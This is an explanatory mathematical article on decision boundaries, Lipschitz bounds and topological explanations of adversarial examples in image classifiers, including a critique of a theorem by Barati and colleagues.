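# Decision boundaries and adversarial examples: topological and geometric explanations

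## What is a decision boundary, and when can a small change cross it?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a finite list, such as "panda" or "wombat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with parameters fitted to labelled examples during training. An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has changed slightly, so that the classifier labels it differently even though the correct label is still the same. Changes too small to see on a screen or hear through a loudspeaker can flip the output of a great many trained networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). One family of explanations starts from geometry. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and an adversarial example lies just across a border from the original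 input.

### Scores, regions and boundaries

A computer stores an image as a list of d numbers, so the image is a point x in d-dimensional space. For example, each handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes it a point in 784-dimensional space. A classifier with two labels typically uses a score function h to compute a single real number h(x), then uses the sign of that number to choose the label. The decision region of a label is the set of inputs that receive that label, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where h is zero.

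A classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) reduces this to the two-class case by subtracting scores. Where classes i and j have the two highest scores, the boundary between them is the set of points where F = f_i − f_j is zero. Much of the theory therefore treats only two classes.

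*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the boundary using labels instead of scores. A point is on the boundary if every ball around it, however small, contains inputs with two different labels. This definition differs from the score-based one only when a score reaches zero without changing sign. For example, h(x) = x² on the real line is zero at x = 0, but if a score of zero counts as positive, every input has the same label and there is no boundary under the second definition.

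### What counts as a small change

The literature mostly uses two measures of the size of a change. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The largest-coordinate distance is the biggest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ a lot. For example, if every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the largest-coordinate distance is 0.1 and the Euclidean distance is 2.8. Below, |x| is the Euclidean length of x.

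A classifier is attackable at x within ε if it gives some input within distance ε of x a different label from x. Otherwise, it is ε-robust at x. Neither definition depends on whether the labels are correct. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, add a ground-truth classifier g, which represents the label a human would give and has an extra value for images that show nothing relevant. They define x′ as an adversarial example to x if the two inputs are close, g gives both the same label other than this extra value, and the trained classifier is right at x and wrong at x′.

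A classifier can be attackable at x without having an adversarial example there. It may already be wrong at x, or the small change may also cross the true border, which makes the new label correct. Most theorems about boundaries concern attackability because proving it doesn't involve g. Proving that adversarial examples exist requires a further premise, usually that the true border is much further away than ε.

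### The discovery in 2013

Two groups discovered the phenomenon independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated it as a security problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. In their setup, an attacker wants a detector to pass a malicious file. The attacker lowers the detector's score by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps in the direction in which the score falls fastest, while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. The method worked against both neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) trained to detect malware in PDF files. Biggio and colleagues noted that barely crossing the boundary is a poor strategy for an attacker, since a small adjustment to the detector's threshold would undo it.

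Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier err. In their best-known pictures, the network AlexNet labels ordinary photographs "ostrich" after a change that people can hardly see. In their tests on MNIST, the direction of a change evidently mattered more than its size. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read still left about half of them correctly classified, while much smaller deliberate changes caused errors every time.

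Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to the nonlinearity of networks and overfitting to the training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The theory is still being developed. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that adversarial perturbations of essentially the smallest possible order exist for a class of image-processing networks with random weights.

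### Continuous scores and jumping labels

A standard network layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple function, the activation, to each coordinate. Each of these steps is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, so the score they produce together is continuous too. Szegedy and colleagues described the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous", which conveys the surprise of adversarial examples but is not literally true. The jump occurs when the classifier turns the score into a label. A score of 0.001 gives one label and a score of −0.001 gives the other, although the two inputs may be almost identical.

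A smooth function has derivatives of every order, but a continuous function may not, and the difference matters whenever an argument relies on derivatives. The most common activation, the ReLU, is continuous but not smooth. It returns t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, leaving a kink where it has no derivative. A network built from ReLUs also has kinks. Its input space is divided into many flat-sided pieces, and the score is an affine function (linear plus a constant) on each one. Softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), closely approximates the ReLU but has no kink, so networks that use it have smooth scores.

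All this assumes that inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Text cannot, so for language models *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) uses edit distance, which counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced.

### A circle as a decision boundary

For example, suppose the inputs are points x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane and the score is h(x) = |x|² − b, with b = 1. The score is negative when x is less than one unit from the origin and positive when it is further away. So one decision region is the open disc inside the unit circle, the other is everything outside the circle, and the boundary is the circle itself.

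A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it. Both regions here are connected. A connected region is simply connected if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. The disc is simply connected, but the outside is not, because a loop around the circle cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. In this sense, the outside has a hole. In three dimensions, the same formula gives a sphere, and the outside is simply connected too, because a loop around the equator can slide over the top and shrink to a point.

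The gradient of h at x points in the direction of fastest increase, and its length is the rate of that increase. In the example it is 2x, which points straight out from the origin and has length 2 on the circle. It is perpendicular to the circle there, as the gradient of any score is to its boundary wherever the gradient is nonzero. A boundary is regular if the score is smooth and its gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary. By the implicit function theorem, a regular boundary is a smooth surface with one dimension less than the input space, such as a curve in the plane or a 783-dimensional surface in the space of MNIST images. Such a surface has codimension 1. The circle is regular because 2x is zero only at the origin, which is not on the circle. If b falls to 0, the circle shrinks to the origin, where the gradient is zero, so the boundary is no longer regular.

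Burfitt and colleagues state that, for two classes and smooth activations, the boundary of a network trained by gradient descent from random starting weights is, with probability 1, a surface of codimension 1. The boundary of a ReLU network can have corners. For example, the score |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 is a small ReLU network, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), and its boundary is a square standing on one corner. The regions have the same topology as before, one without a hole and one with a hole, but the gradient of the score does not exist at the four corners.

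The regularity of a decision boundary doesn't determine its distance from a data point. Circles of radius one and one million centered at the origin are equally regular, but a data point at the origin must move a million times farther to cross the larger one.

### How far away the boundary must be

The distance to the boundary depends on how fast the score can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function h is the smallest number L such that |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. For a score that is differentiable on the whole input space, L is the greatest length that the gradient reaches or approaches.

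The basic bound takes two lines. Let y be any point on the boundary, so that h(y) = 0. The inequality becomes |h(x)| ≤ L|x − y|, and dividing by L gives

distance from x to the boundary ≥ |h(x)| / L.

Therefore, no change to x of size ε < |h(x)|/L can alter the classifier's decision. With several classes, the gap between the two highest scores replaces |h(x)|. For Euclidean distance, the denominator is also multiplied by √2, because a small change can lower the top score while raising the runner-up.

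The score and L mean little on their own, because multiplying h by 10 multiplies both by 10 and leaves the boundary where it was. For the square, the score has L = √2. At the origin |h| = 1, so the bound is 1/√2 (about 0.71), which is exactly the distance to the nearest side. At the point (2, 0), |h| is again 1 and the bound is again 0.71, but the nearest boundary point is the corner (1, 0), at distance 1.

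For the circle the bound fails in a different way. The gradient 2x grows without limit, so |x|² − 1 has no finite L on the whole plane. Petersen and Zech give a local version of the bound, which measures steepness as the largest change in score from x per unit distance, among points within some radius R of x. The guaranteed distance is then the smaller of R and |h(x)| divided by that steepness. For the circle with Euclidean distance and the best choice of R, this gives 1 at the origin, which is exact, and about 0.65 at distance 2 from the origin, where the true answer is 1. Another remedy is to replace the score with one that gives the same regions, such as |x| − 1, which has L = 1 and whose absolute value is the distance to the circle at every point. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed so that the score approximates the signed distance to the boundary.

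L is hard to determine for real networks. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper limit, but it is usually far too high. Ten layers that each at most double a change give a limit of 1,024, even if no input leads to a doubling in all ten. Attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, have no finite constant over all inputs, as Luo and colleagues explain, though they do have one on any bounded set. Some researchers therefore design networks to have a small, known L. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that one earlier network of this kind correctly labels 71.6% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For 49.0% of the test images, the label is both correct and guaranteed not to change within a Euclidean distance of 108/255, or about 0.42. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in such an image, that distance is a change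 of about two brightness levels out of 255 in each number.

Under this bound, a small L keeps the boundary away from inputs with large scores, but a large L only means that the boundary could be close. Szegedy and colleagues made this distinction when they computed limits for their own networks layer by layer and found them large.

### Having a boundary and being near it

If a continuous classifier gives two inputs different labels, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and inputs on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. Some inputs are therefore attackable within every ε, however small. No training method can remove them unless it produces a classifier that gives every input the same label.

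How often a small change can cross the boundary depends on where the data are. In the circle example, the inputs within 0.01 of the boundary fill a ring with an area of about 0.13. The ring contains no data if the points form two tight clusters, one at the origin and one two units away, but it contains all the data if every point lies 1.005 units from the origin. The classifier and the topology of its regions are the same in both cases.

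A classifier can label every data point correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to some of them, as a simplified version of an example from Petersen and Zech shows. The data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane between −1 and 1, excluding 0, and the correct label is the sign of x₁. A classifier that uses the sign of 0.1x₁ + 0.995x₂ labels every data point correctly. But its boundary is a line that runs almost along the axis, so a change of about 0.1 is enough to flip the label of the point (1, 0), even though the true border, x₁ = 0, is 1 unit away.

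Topology can be used to prove that a decision boundary exists and that it is usually a regular surface. Proving that the boundary passes close to real images, such as photographs of pandas, requires distances, probability or data, because topology does not measure distance. Every classifier that uses two labels has some inputs next to its boundary, so an explanation of adversarial examples has to show why real data are among them.

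## Does continuity alone make a classifier vulnerable?

The shortest topological explanation of adversarial examples uses only the continuity of the classifier's score, which means a decision boundary lies somewhere between any two inputs with different labels. The argument is correct, but it only gives an upper bound on an input's distance from the boundary. For standard image datasets, that bound is larger than the changes that fool networks.

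### The crossing between two inputs

Suppose the score h is continuous, with h(a) > 0 and h(b) < 0, and a and b are a distance D apart. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point a + t(b − a) moves along the straight segment from a to b. The score at that point changes continuously from positive to negative, so by the intermediate value theorem it is zero at some t*. The crossing point is t*D from a and (1 − t*)D from b. These distances add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or less.

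This holds in any number of dimensions and for both measures of distance, but D/2 is small only if the two differently labelled inputs are already close together. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so two images are at most 1 apart under the largest-coordinate distance, and the argument always gives 0.5 or less. But a change of up to 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, and it is not a mistake for a classifier to stop labelling the image "panda" at that point.

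The argument doesn't need continuity either. If a rule gives a and b different labels, the segment from a to b contains a point where the unbroken stretch of a's label ends. Every ball around that point contains inputs with both labels, so even a classifier with a discontinuous score has a boundary within D/2 of a or b.

Continuity gives a classifier a little protection. If the score function h is continuous and h(x) > 0, then h is positive on some ball around x. The same argument applies to negative scores, so every input with a nonzero score is robust at some radius, though that radius may be too small to be useful. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, define a classification as robust at an input if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that input. They object that an earlier framework, which used ordinary Euclidean neighbourhoods, counted too many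 models as robust.

### A continuous score with a guaranteed margin

If the classes are far apart, a continuous classifier can keep its boundary far from all of them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved this with an explicit formula. Let P be the set of positive inputs and N the set of negative ones, and suppose that every member of P is at least 2r from every member of N. Write dist(x, P) for the distance from x to the nearest member of P. The score is

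h(x) = (dist(x, N) − dist(x, P)) / 2r.

Its sign gives x the label of the nearer class.

Moving x by δ changes its distance to either set by at most δ, by the triangle inequality. The numerator therefore changes by at most 2δ and the score by at most δ/r, so h is continuous with a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1/r. At a positive input, dist(x, P) is 0 and dist(x, N) is at least 2r, so h(x) ≥ 1. At a negative input, h(x) ≤ −1 for the same reason. Every member of either class is therefore at least |h(x)|/L ≥ r from the boundary, so a change smaller than r cannot alter its label.

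For example, suppose the only positive input is the origin of the plane and the negative inputs are (4, 0) and (0, 6). The closest two inputs with opposite labels are 4 apart, so r = 2 and L is at most 1/2.

| Input | Distance to N | Distance to P | Score | Guaranteed distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| (0, 6) | 0 | 6 | −1.5 | 3 |
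| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All four guarantees are exact here. The boundary consists of two half-lines that meet at a right angle at (2, 3). This corner makes the boundary non-regular but does not reduce the margin.

No classifier can guarantee a radius larger than r for both members of the closest pair, since the crossing argument puts one of them within r of the boundary. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, use the ratio ρ of the desired safe radius to half the smallest distance between classes. If ρ is above 1, the safe balls around some opposite pair overlap, and no function, continuous or not, can achieve the desired radius. If ρ is below 1, a continuous function can achieve it. Continuity makes a difference only at ρ = 1, where two open balls touch and a continuous function that is constant on each would need two values at the point of contact.

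In *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) argue that continuity can still conflict with robust accuracy when the input domain has holes. However, the distance score is continuous on the whole space.

### How far apart image classes are

Yang and colleagues also tested whether real images satisfy the assumption. For each training image in four collections, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the largest-coordinate distance. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The last column below is half the measured distance, which is the radius r that the construction guarantees.

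| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the separation as three to seven times the usual attack size, although for Restricted ImageNet it is 36 times. The guaranteed radius, which is the fairer comparison, ranges from 1.5 times the attack size for SVHN to 18 times for Restricted ImageNet.

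The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few bad examples. SVHN contains one very noisy image and one image that appears twice with different labels, so no classifier can get both copies right. The 0.094 in the table was calculated after removing three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images.

On CIFAR-10, a continuous classifier could keep its boundary at least 0.106 away from every training image. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the same images. It labelled 93.8% of the test images correctly, but none of them once an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Continuity cannot be the reason for this failure, because a continuous classifier could also have the safer boundary.

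The theorem concerns every image that could belong to a class, but the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and reply that test images were also far from training images of other classes (at least 0.220 on CIFAR-10), so any very close pairs must be rare. This seems reasonable for curated collections, but less so for a self-driving car's camera, which will record many things that nobody selected as clear examples of their class.

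### Nearness for a classifier and for a person

All of these distances are in pixel values, but people do not compare images pixel by pixel. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, based an explanation on this difference. They model both the classifier and a human labeller, whom they call the oracle, as a step that extracts features from the input and a simple rule that picks a label from those features. The distance d₁ measures how much two inputs differ in the features the classifier uses, and d₂ does the same for the features the human uses. An adversarial example is an input that is close to the original under d₂ and has the same human label, but gets a different label from the classifier.

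Wang and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition for robustness in this sense: any two inputs closer than some threshold δ₂ for the human must be closer than a threshold δ₁ for the classifier. They call the classifier's topology "finer" under this condition, though in standard usage it would be coarser.

For example, suppose the data are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a person looks only at x₁, and the classifier uses the sign of x₁ + x₂. Both label the data correctly. But changing x₂ from 1 to −1.5 at the first point lowers the classifier's score from 2 to −0.5, which flips its label, while the person sees no change. Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that a single unnecessary feature can make an accurate classifier vulnerable. A classifier that lacks a feature the person needs, and has no unnecessary ones, is robust but inaccurate.

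The theorem assumes much more than continuity. Its main assumption, which Wang and colleagues call continuity "almost everywhere", requires that two inputs closer than δ₁ in the classifier's features get the same label with probability 1. Ordinary continuous networks need not have such a margin. The "only if" half of the theorem also assumes that the classifier uses every feature it extracts. In the example, a classifier that computes x₂ but gives it zero weight is perfectly robust, even though two inputs that are identical to the person can be far apart in its features.

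A further corollary, which the paper sums up as "norm doesn't matter", shows the problem with leaving out distances. It implies that a classifier using the same features as the human is robust whichever norms the two use to measure distance. The Euclidean and largest-coordinate distances do define the same open sets, and so the same topology. But a classifier with a safe radius of 0.1 in Euclidean distance may have almost no protection against a change of 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit, because the Euclidean size of that change is 28 times the safe radius.

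In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) divided the space of CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least variation among the images. Removing the first 512 directions left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. A network trained on only the last 1,024 directions, which held 0.02% of the variation, reached 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. Networks can evidently read labels from patterns that are probably too faint for a person to use, and a small change to the image can overwrite such patterns.

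### A robust network built from triangles

A neural network can do the same job as the distance score formula. In *Simplicial-Map Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2021) explicitly constructed a robust network with two hidden layers, without any training.

In the plane, the method joins the data points into triangles. Any input inside a triangle is a weighted average of its three corners, with weights that add up to 1. The score for a class is the total weight of the corners that belong to it. In d dimensions, simplices with d + 1 corners replace the triangles. Extra corners labeled "unknown" surround the data. The resulting scores are continuous, and the network labels every data point correctly.

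Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues prove that this plain version is not robust under a strict definition, which requires that no change of size r can move any input from one label to another, even if the input is not a data point. In one of their examples, the data points (4, 8) and (8, 4) have different labels, and the scores tie at (6, 6). Inputs just on either side of (6, 6) have opposite labels, so the network fails the requirement even though both data points are about 2.8 away from the tie. By the crossing argument, every classifier that assigns one of two labels to every input also fails it.

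They widen the boundary into a band where the top scores tie and the network gives no label. Suppose the data points are −1 and 1 on a line, the original score is x, and r = 0.3. The new score is zero from −0.3 to 0.3 and changes steadily outside that band, reaching −1 and 1 at the data points. An input at 0.35 is labeled positive, and any change smaller than 0.3 leaves it positive or puts it in the band. To get the opposite label, an attacker must now move the data point at 1 by more than 1.3, rather than more than 1. But this robustness comes partly from abstaining, since a move of 0.7 is enough to make the network give no label.

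The construction also requires a very large amount of computation. The first hidden layer has d + 1 neurons for every simplex, or 785 for MNIST digits. To approximate the widened boundary, the method repeatedly cuts each simplex into smaller ones. Gonzalez-Diaz, Gutiérrez-Naranjo and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2024) explain in *SIMAP* that each cut produces one piece for every ordering of the corners. A triangle gives 6 pieces, but a simplex in ten dimensions gives about 40 million. They add that the usual method for finding the initial simplices becomes difficult in high dimensions with more than a few hundred data points.

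Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *Trainable and Explainable Simplicial Map Neural Networks*, acknowledged that the original simplicial map networks generalise poorly and that nobody had used them in practice. Their trainable version performed about as well as a small ordinary network on artificial data with two to five features. The dimension of images would have to be reduced drastically before the method could be used on them. The construction proves that robust networks exist, but it is not a practical way to build one.

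### From the training images to new ones

Ordinary ReLU networks can fit a training set robustly with far fewer parameters. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that about N·d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for N training points in d dimensions if the safe radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes. Using Euclidean distance, Kim and colleagues worked out how the number of parameters needed depends on the ratio ρ. They proved that robustness adds essentially no parameters when ρ is below 1/(5N√d), which is about one in eight million for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. At ρ = 0.5, a robust fit to some data sets in 784 dimensions requires at least 196 neurons in the first layer.

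None of this guarantees anything about new inputs. The distance score uses the distance to the whole class, including images that nobody has collected. Using only the distance to the training images gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. That classifier is robust at its training images but may be wrong almost anywhere else.

Prach and Lampert constructed a family of problems in which this gap is as large as it could be. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule φ turns them into a label of +1 or −1. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. A classifier that reads the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can always defeat it with a change slightly larger than δ. Inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the first d − 1 coordinates,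 so the classes are at least 2 apart and r = 1. A robust classifier therefore exists, but finding it requires learning φ.

With 1,000 training examples, their theorem uses d = 17. The first 16 coordinates have 65,536 possible combinations, and the examples cover at most 1.5% of them. For the remaining combinations, the training data contain no information about φ, so any method can only guess once an attacker has erased the last coordinate. Averaged over all rules φ, every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%. Li and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that, for some well-separated classes, a network's size must grow exponentially with d to achieve low robust test error, even though a flat boundary separates the classes.

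These are worst cases, and photographs are not labeled by an arbitrary rule. Human vision is also evidence that an accurate and robust classifier of photographs exists. Still, experiments on real images show a similar gap. Yang and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network classified 43.5% of test images correctly, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy on training images. Another robust training method, combined with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), reached 52.3% and cut the gap to 26 points. On MNIST the gap was only two or three points, so its size depends heavily on the data.

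Li and colleagues conjecture that the gap comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks. Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that, for CIFAR-10, the amount of data currently matters more. They trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which let them certify robustness rather than infer it from failed attacks. One of these networks was almost perfectly robust on the training set to changes of Euclidean size 1, but did much worse on test images. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. More computation on the same data helped much less. Larger networks may become necessary with far more data. For some problems, there are also proofs that training can miss a stable network even though one exists.

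## Can locally robust classifiers always be joined into one continuous classifier?

Barati and colleagues start from a collection of classifiers, each continuous and reliable in its own part of the input space, and ask when a single continuous classifier can replace them all. They argue that holes in the space can make this impossible, and that this impossibility is why networks have adversarial examples. Holes can create this obstruction for complex-valued functions, but not for two-label classifiers with real scores, because a nonzero real score can only be positive or negative, while a nonzero complex number can have any angle.

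### Joining by subtraction and by division

Suppose that overlapping open regions Ω_k cover the inputs, and each has its own continuous score h_k. Barati and colleagues require each local classifier to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which roughly means that training on enough examples very probably gives a low error. Two scores may differ where their regions overlap, so switching from one to the other can create a jump.

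Their first smoothing problem removes the jump by subtraction. The task is to find continuous corrections g_k such that

h_k − h_l = g_k − g_l wherever Ω_k and Ω_l overlap.

Then h_k − g_k equals h_l − g_l on the overlap, and the corrected pieces form one continuous score. This problem always has a solution. One solution uses continuous weights ρ_k that are never negative, add up to 1 at every input, and vanish outside their own regions. The corrections g_k = Σ ρ_l(h_k − h_l) then turn every local score into the same weighted average, Σ ρ_l h_l.

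An average can be zero in the wrong places, however. The scores x and −x on the real line have the same boundary, x = 0, but their equal-weight average is zero everywhere. For classification, Barati and colleagues therefore prefer a second smoothing problem, which uses division. The corrections g_k must be continuous and never zero, and must satisfy

h_k / h_l = g_k / g_l wherever Ω_k and Ω_l overlap.

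The joint score is h_k/g_k. Since g_k is never zero, the joint score is zero exactly where h_k is, so the joint classifier has the same decision boundary as the local classifiers. For example, if the local scores are x and −x, dividing them by the corrections 1 and −1 respectively gives the joint score x.

Division can fail when the domain has a hole. An example is the ring between the circles of radius 1 and 2, where the boundary is a single cut along the horizontal axis from (1, 0) to (2, 0). Near the cut, the score is x₂, which is zero on the cut and changes sign across it. On the rest of the ring, the score is the constant 1. To join the two scores, the ratio of their corrections would have to equal x₂ on the overlap, which is positive just above the cut and negative just below. But each correction is continuous and never zero on a connected region, so it keeps one sign, and so does the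 ratio. This conflict does not arise in a disc, which has no hole, because a cut from edge to edge always separates it into two sides.

### The theorem in complex variables

Barati and colleagues state their main theorem for complex variables, where such joining problems have a long history. A complex number z = x + iy is a pair of real numbers, so a point with n complex coordinates has 2n real ones. We can draw z as an arrow in the plane with a length, |z|, and a direction, called its phase. A function of complex variables is holomorphic if it has a derivative in the complex sense. Korevaar and Wiegerinck (2011) explain in *Several Complex Variables* that this strong condition forces the function to equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials are holomorphic, but the length |z| is not.

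The theorem also requires a domain of holomorphy, which is a region with a holomorphic function that can't be extended past any part of the region's boundary. Every convex region qualifies, and so do some regions with holes.

Let Ω be such a domain and M the correct decision boundary inside it. Suppose that near each of its points, M is the zero set of some non-constant holomorphic function f_k. Then, by the theorem, a continuous PAC classifier with real scores exists on Ω if and only if a single holomorphic function f, defined on all of Ω, is zero exactly on M.

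The proof of the "if" half uses the score |f(z)|·t(z), where t is the correct label, +1 or −1. The proof of the "only if" half starts from a continuous score h and uses the ratios f_k/h as a continuous solution to the division problem. It then applies Kiyoshi Oka's result that, on a domain of holomorphy, the classical version of the division problem has a holomorphic solution exactly when it has a continuous one (described in Huckleberry's *Karl Stein (1913-2000)*, 2010).

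### How a hole blocks division

*On Oka's Extra-Zero Problem* (Abe, Hamano and Noguchi, 2011) discusses a case where no solution exists. The domain is the set of all pairs (z, w) of nonzero complex numbers, and M is the curve w = zⁱ. Excluding zero creates the holes in the domain. The torus of pairs where z and w both have absolute value 1 surrounds one of them.

On the torus, z is determined by its angle θ, and the possible values of zⁱ are the positive real numbers e^(−θ−2πk) for integers k. The only positive real number of length 1 is 1, so the curve meets the torus only at (1, 1). Near that point, w − zⁱ is approximately θ + iφ, where φ is the angle of w, so its phase turns once along a small loop that goes once around the point on the torus.

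Suppose that a holomorphic function F on the whole domain were zero exactly on the curve. Its phase would turn at least once around (1, 1). The torus can be cut open into a square with (1, 1) in the middle. F has no other zero in the square, so its phase must turn the same number of times along the square's edge. But opposite sides of the square are the same circle on the torus, and going around the edge covers them in opposite directions. Their contributions cancel, so the total is zero, which contradicts the turning around (1, 1) and shows that F cannot exist.

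Huckleberry recounts that Karl Stein worked out this kind of obstruction in the late 1930s by counting the crossings between M and closed surfaces such as the torus. In a convex domain, every closed surface can shrink to a point, and the division problem always has a solution.

### From pointwise convergence to adversarial regions

Barati and colleagues connect the missing function to adversarial examples by considering a sequence of ever larger continuous classifiers trained on ever more data. The sequence converges pointwise to a target if the error at each fixed input tends to zero, however slowly, and uniformly if the largest error over all inputs tends to zero.

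*An Analytic Framework for Robust Training of Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2022), an earlier paper by the same group, illustrates the difference with the powers xⁿ on the open interval from 0 to 1. At each x, the powers tend to 0 as n grows, but not uniformly. For n = 100, the value is below 0.00003 everywhere up to x = 0.9, but still about 0.5 at x = 0.993. Someone who tested only inputs below 0.9 would wrongly conclude that x¹⁰⁰ is close to 0 on the whole interval.

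A uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. So if the best robust classifier has no continuous representation, networks can converge to it only pointwise. They may still converge uniformly on natural images, which gives excellent test results, while remaining wrong in regions that nobody tests. Barati and colleagues identify these regions with adversarial regions. They propose training different continuous classifiers for different regions and switching between them. The observed conflict between accuracy and robustness would then result from requiring a single continuous function.

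They support this picture with a theorem from *On Limits of Sequences of Holomorphic Functions* (Krantz, 2010). If a sequence of holomorphic functions converges pointwise, its limit is holomorphic on a dense open part of the domain, and the convergence is uniform on compact (closed and bounded) subsets of that part. Krantz constructs an example on a square where the limit is 1 on two perpendicular lines and 0 everywhere else. But Krantz notes that no such theorem holds for real analytic functions, the real counterparts of holomorphic ones, because polynomials can converge uniformly to any continuous function. The theorem therefore can't be applied directly to networks with real inputs.

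Scores can fail to converge uniformly even when each classifier labels every point off the border correctly. The continuous functions tanh(nx) converge pointwise to the sign of x, but not uniformly, because the sign function is discontinuous. Yet each of them gives every nonzero x the correct label. For n = 1,000, the score is below 0.5 in absolute value only within about 0.00055 of the true border. A failure of uniform convergence therefore allows adversarial regions but does not imply that they exist.

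### A continuous score for every boundary

The theorem's "only if" half is false as stated. For any closed set M, the distance dist(x, M) is a continuous function of x that is zero exactly on M. Multiply it by the correct label:

h(x) = t(x) · dist(x, M).

The score h is continuous away from the boundary M because the label is locally constant there, and it is continuous on M because the distance to M tends to zero from every side. This works in any domain, with any number of holes. Every input off M gets its correct label, and inputs on M tie. With more than two classes, the score for each class can be the distance to the nearest input outside its region.

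The formula is nearly the same as the one in the proof by Barati and colleagues, with the distance in place of |f|. Their construction only requires |f| to be continuous and to be zero exactly on M. The distance has both properties, whether or not f exists.

The other half of the proof is mistaken because the ratio f_k/h is never a continuous correction across M. In the simplest case, f is z and h is |z|. The ratio z/|z| has length 1 and points in the direction of z, so it takes every direction arbitrarily close to zero and has no limit there. No other real score h would help, because a non-constant holomorphic function points in all directions near its zeros, and dividing by a real number can only keep or reverse the direction.

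Barati and colleagues also cite a textbook example of a surface M for which, they write, no continuous function vanishes only on M, but the distance to M is continuous and does exactly that. Huckleberry's description of the classical problem includes the missing requirement that the function vanish on M "exactly of order one". For a complex function, this means that its phase makes one full turn around M. The distance to M is real and never negative, so its phase does not turn and the torus argument does not apply.

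### Two labels need a wall

The theorem's M also cannot serve as a decision boundary, because it has real codimension 2 and a boundary that separates two labels must have codimension 1. M is defined by one complex equation, which amounts to two real ones because the real and imaginary parts must both be zero. A path can therefore go around M, as it can go around a point in the plane or a wire in a room. If the domain is connected and labels change only on M, all the inputs off M have the same label.

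One could try to rescue the theorem by considering only the real points of M, since pixel values are real. For example, z₁² + z₂² = 1 defines a surface in four real dimensions, but its real points form the unit circle, which does separate the plane. Barati and colleagues link real and complex inputs in a similar way, using the tube over a real region X, which consists of all complex points whose real parts lie in X. If X is convex, so is its tube, and the division problem is always solvable. If X is open and connected but not convex, Salomon Bochner's 1938 theorem shows that its tube is not a domain of holomorphy, so the argument does not apply. No tube over a connected region therefore both meets the theorem's assumptions and has the holes that the obstruction needs.

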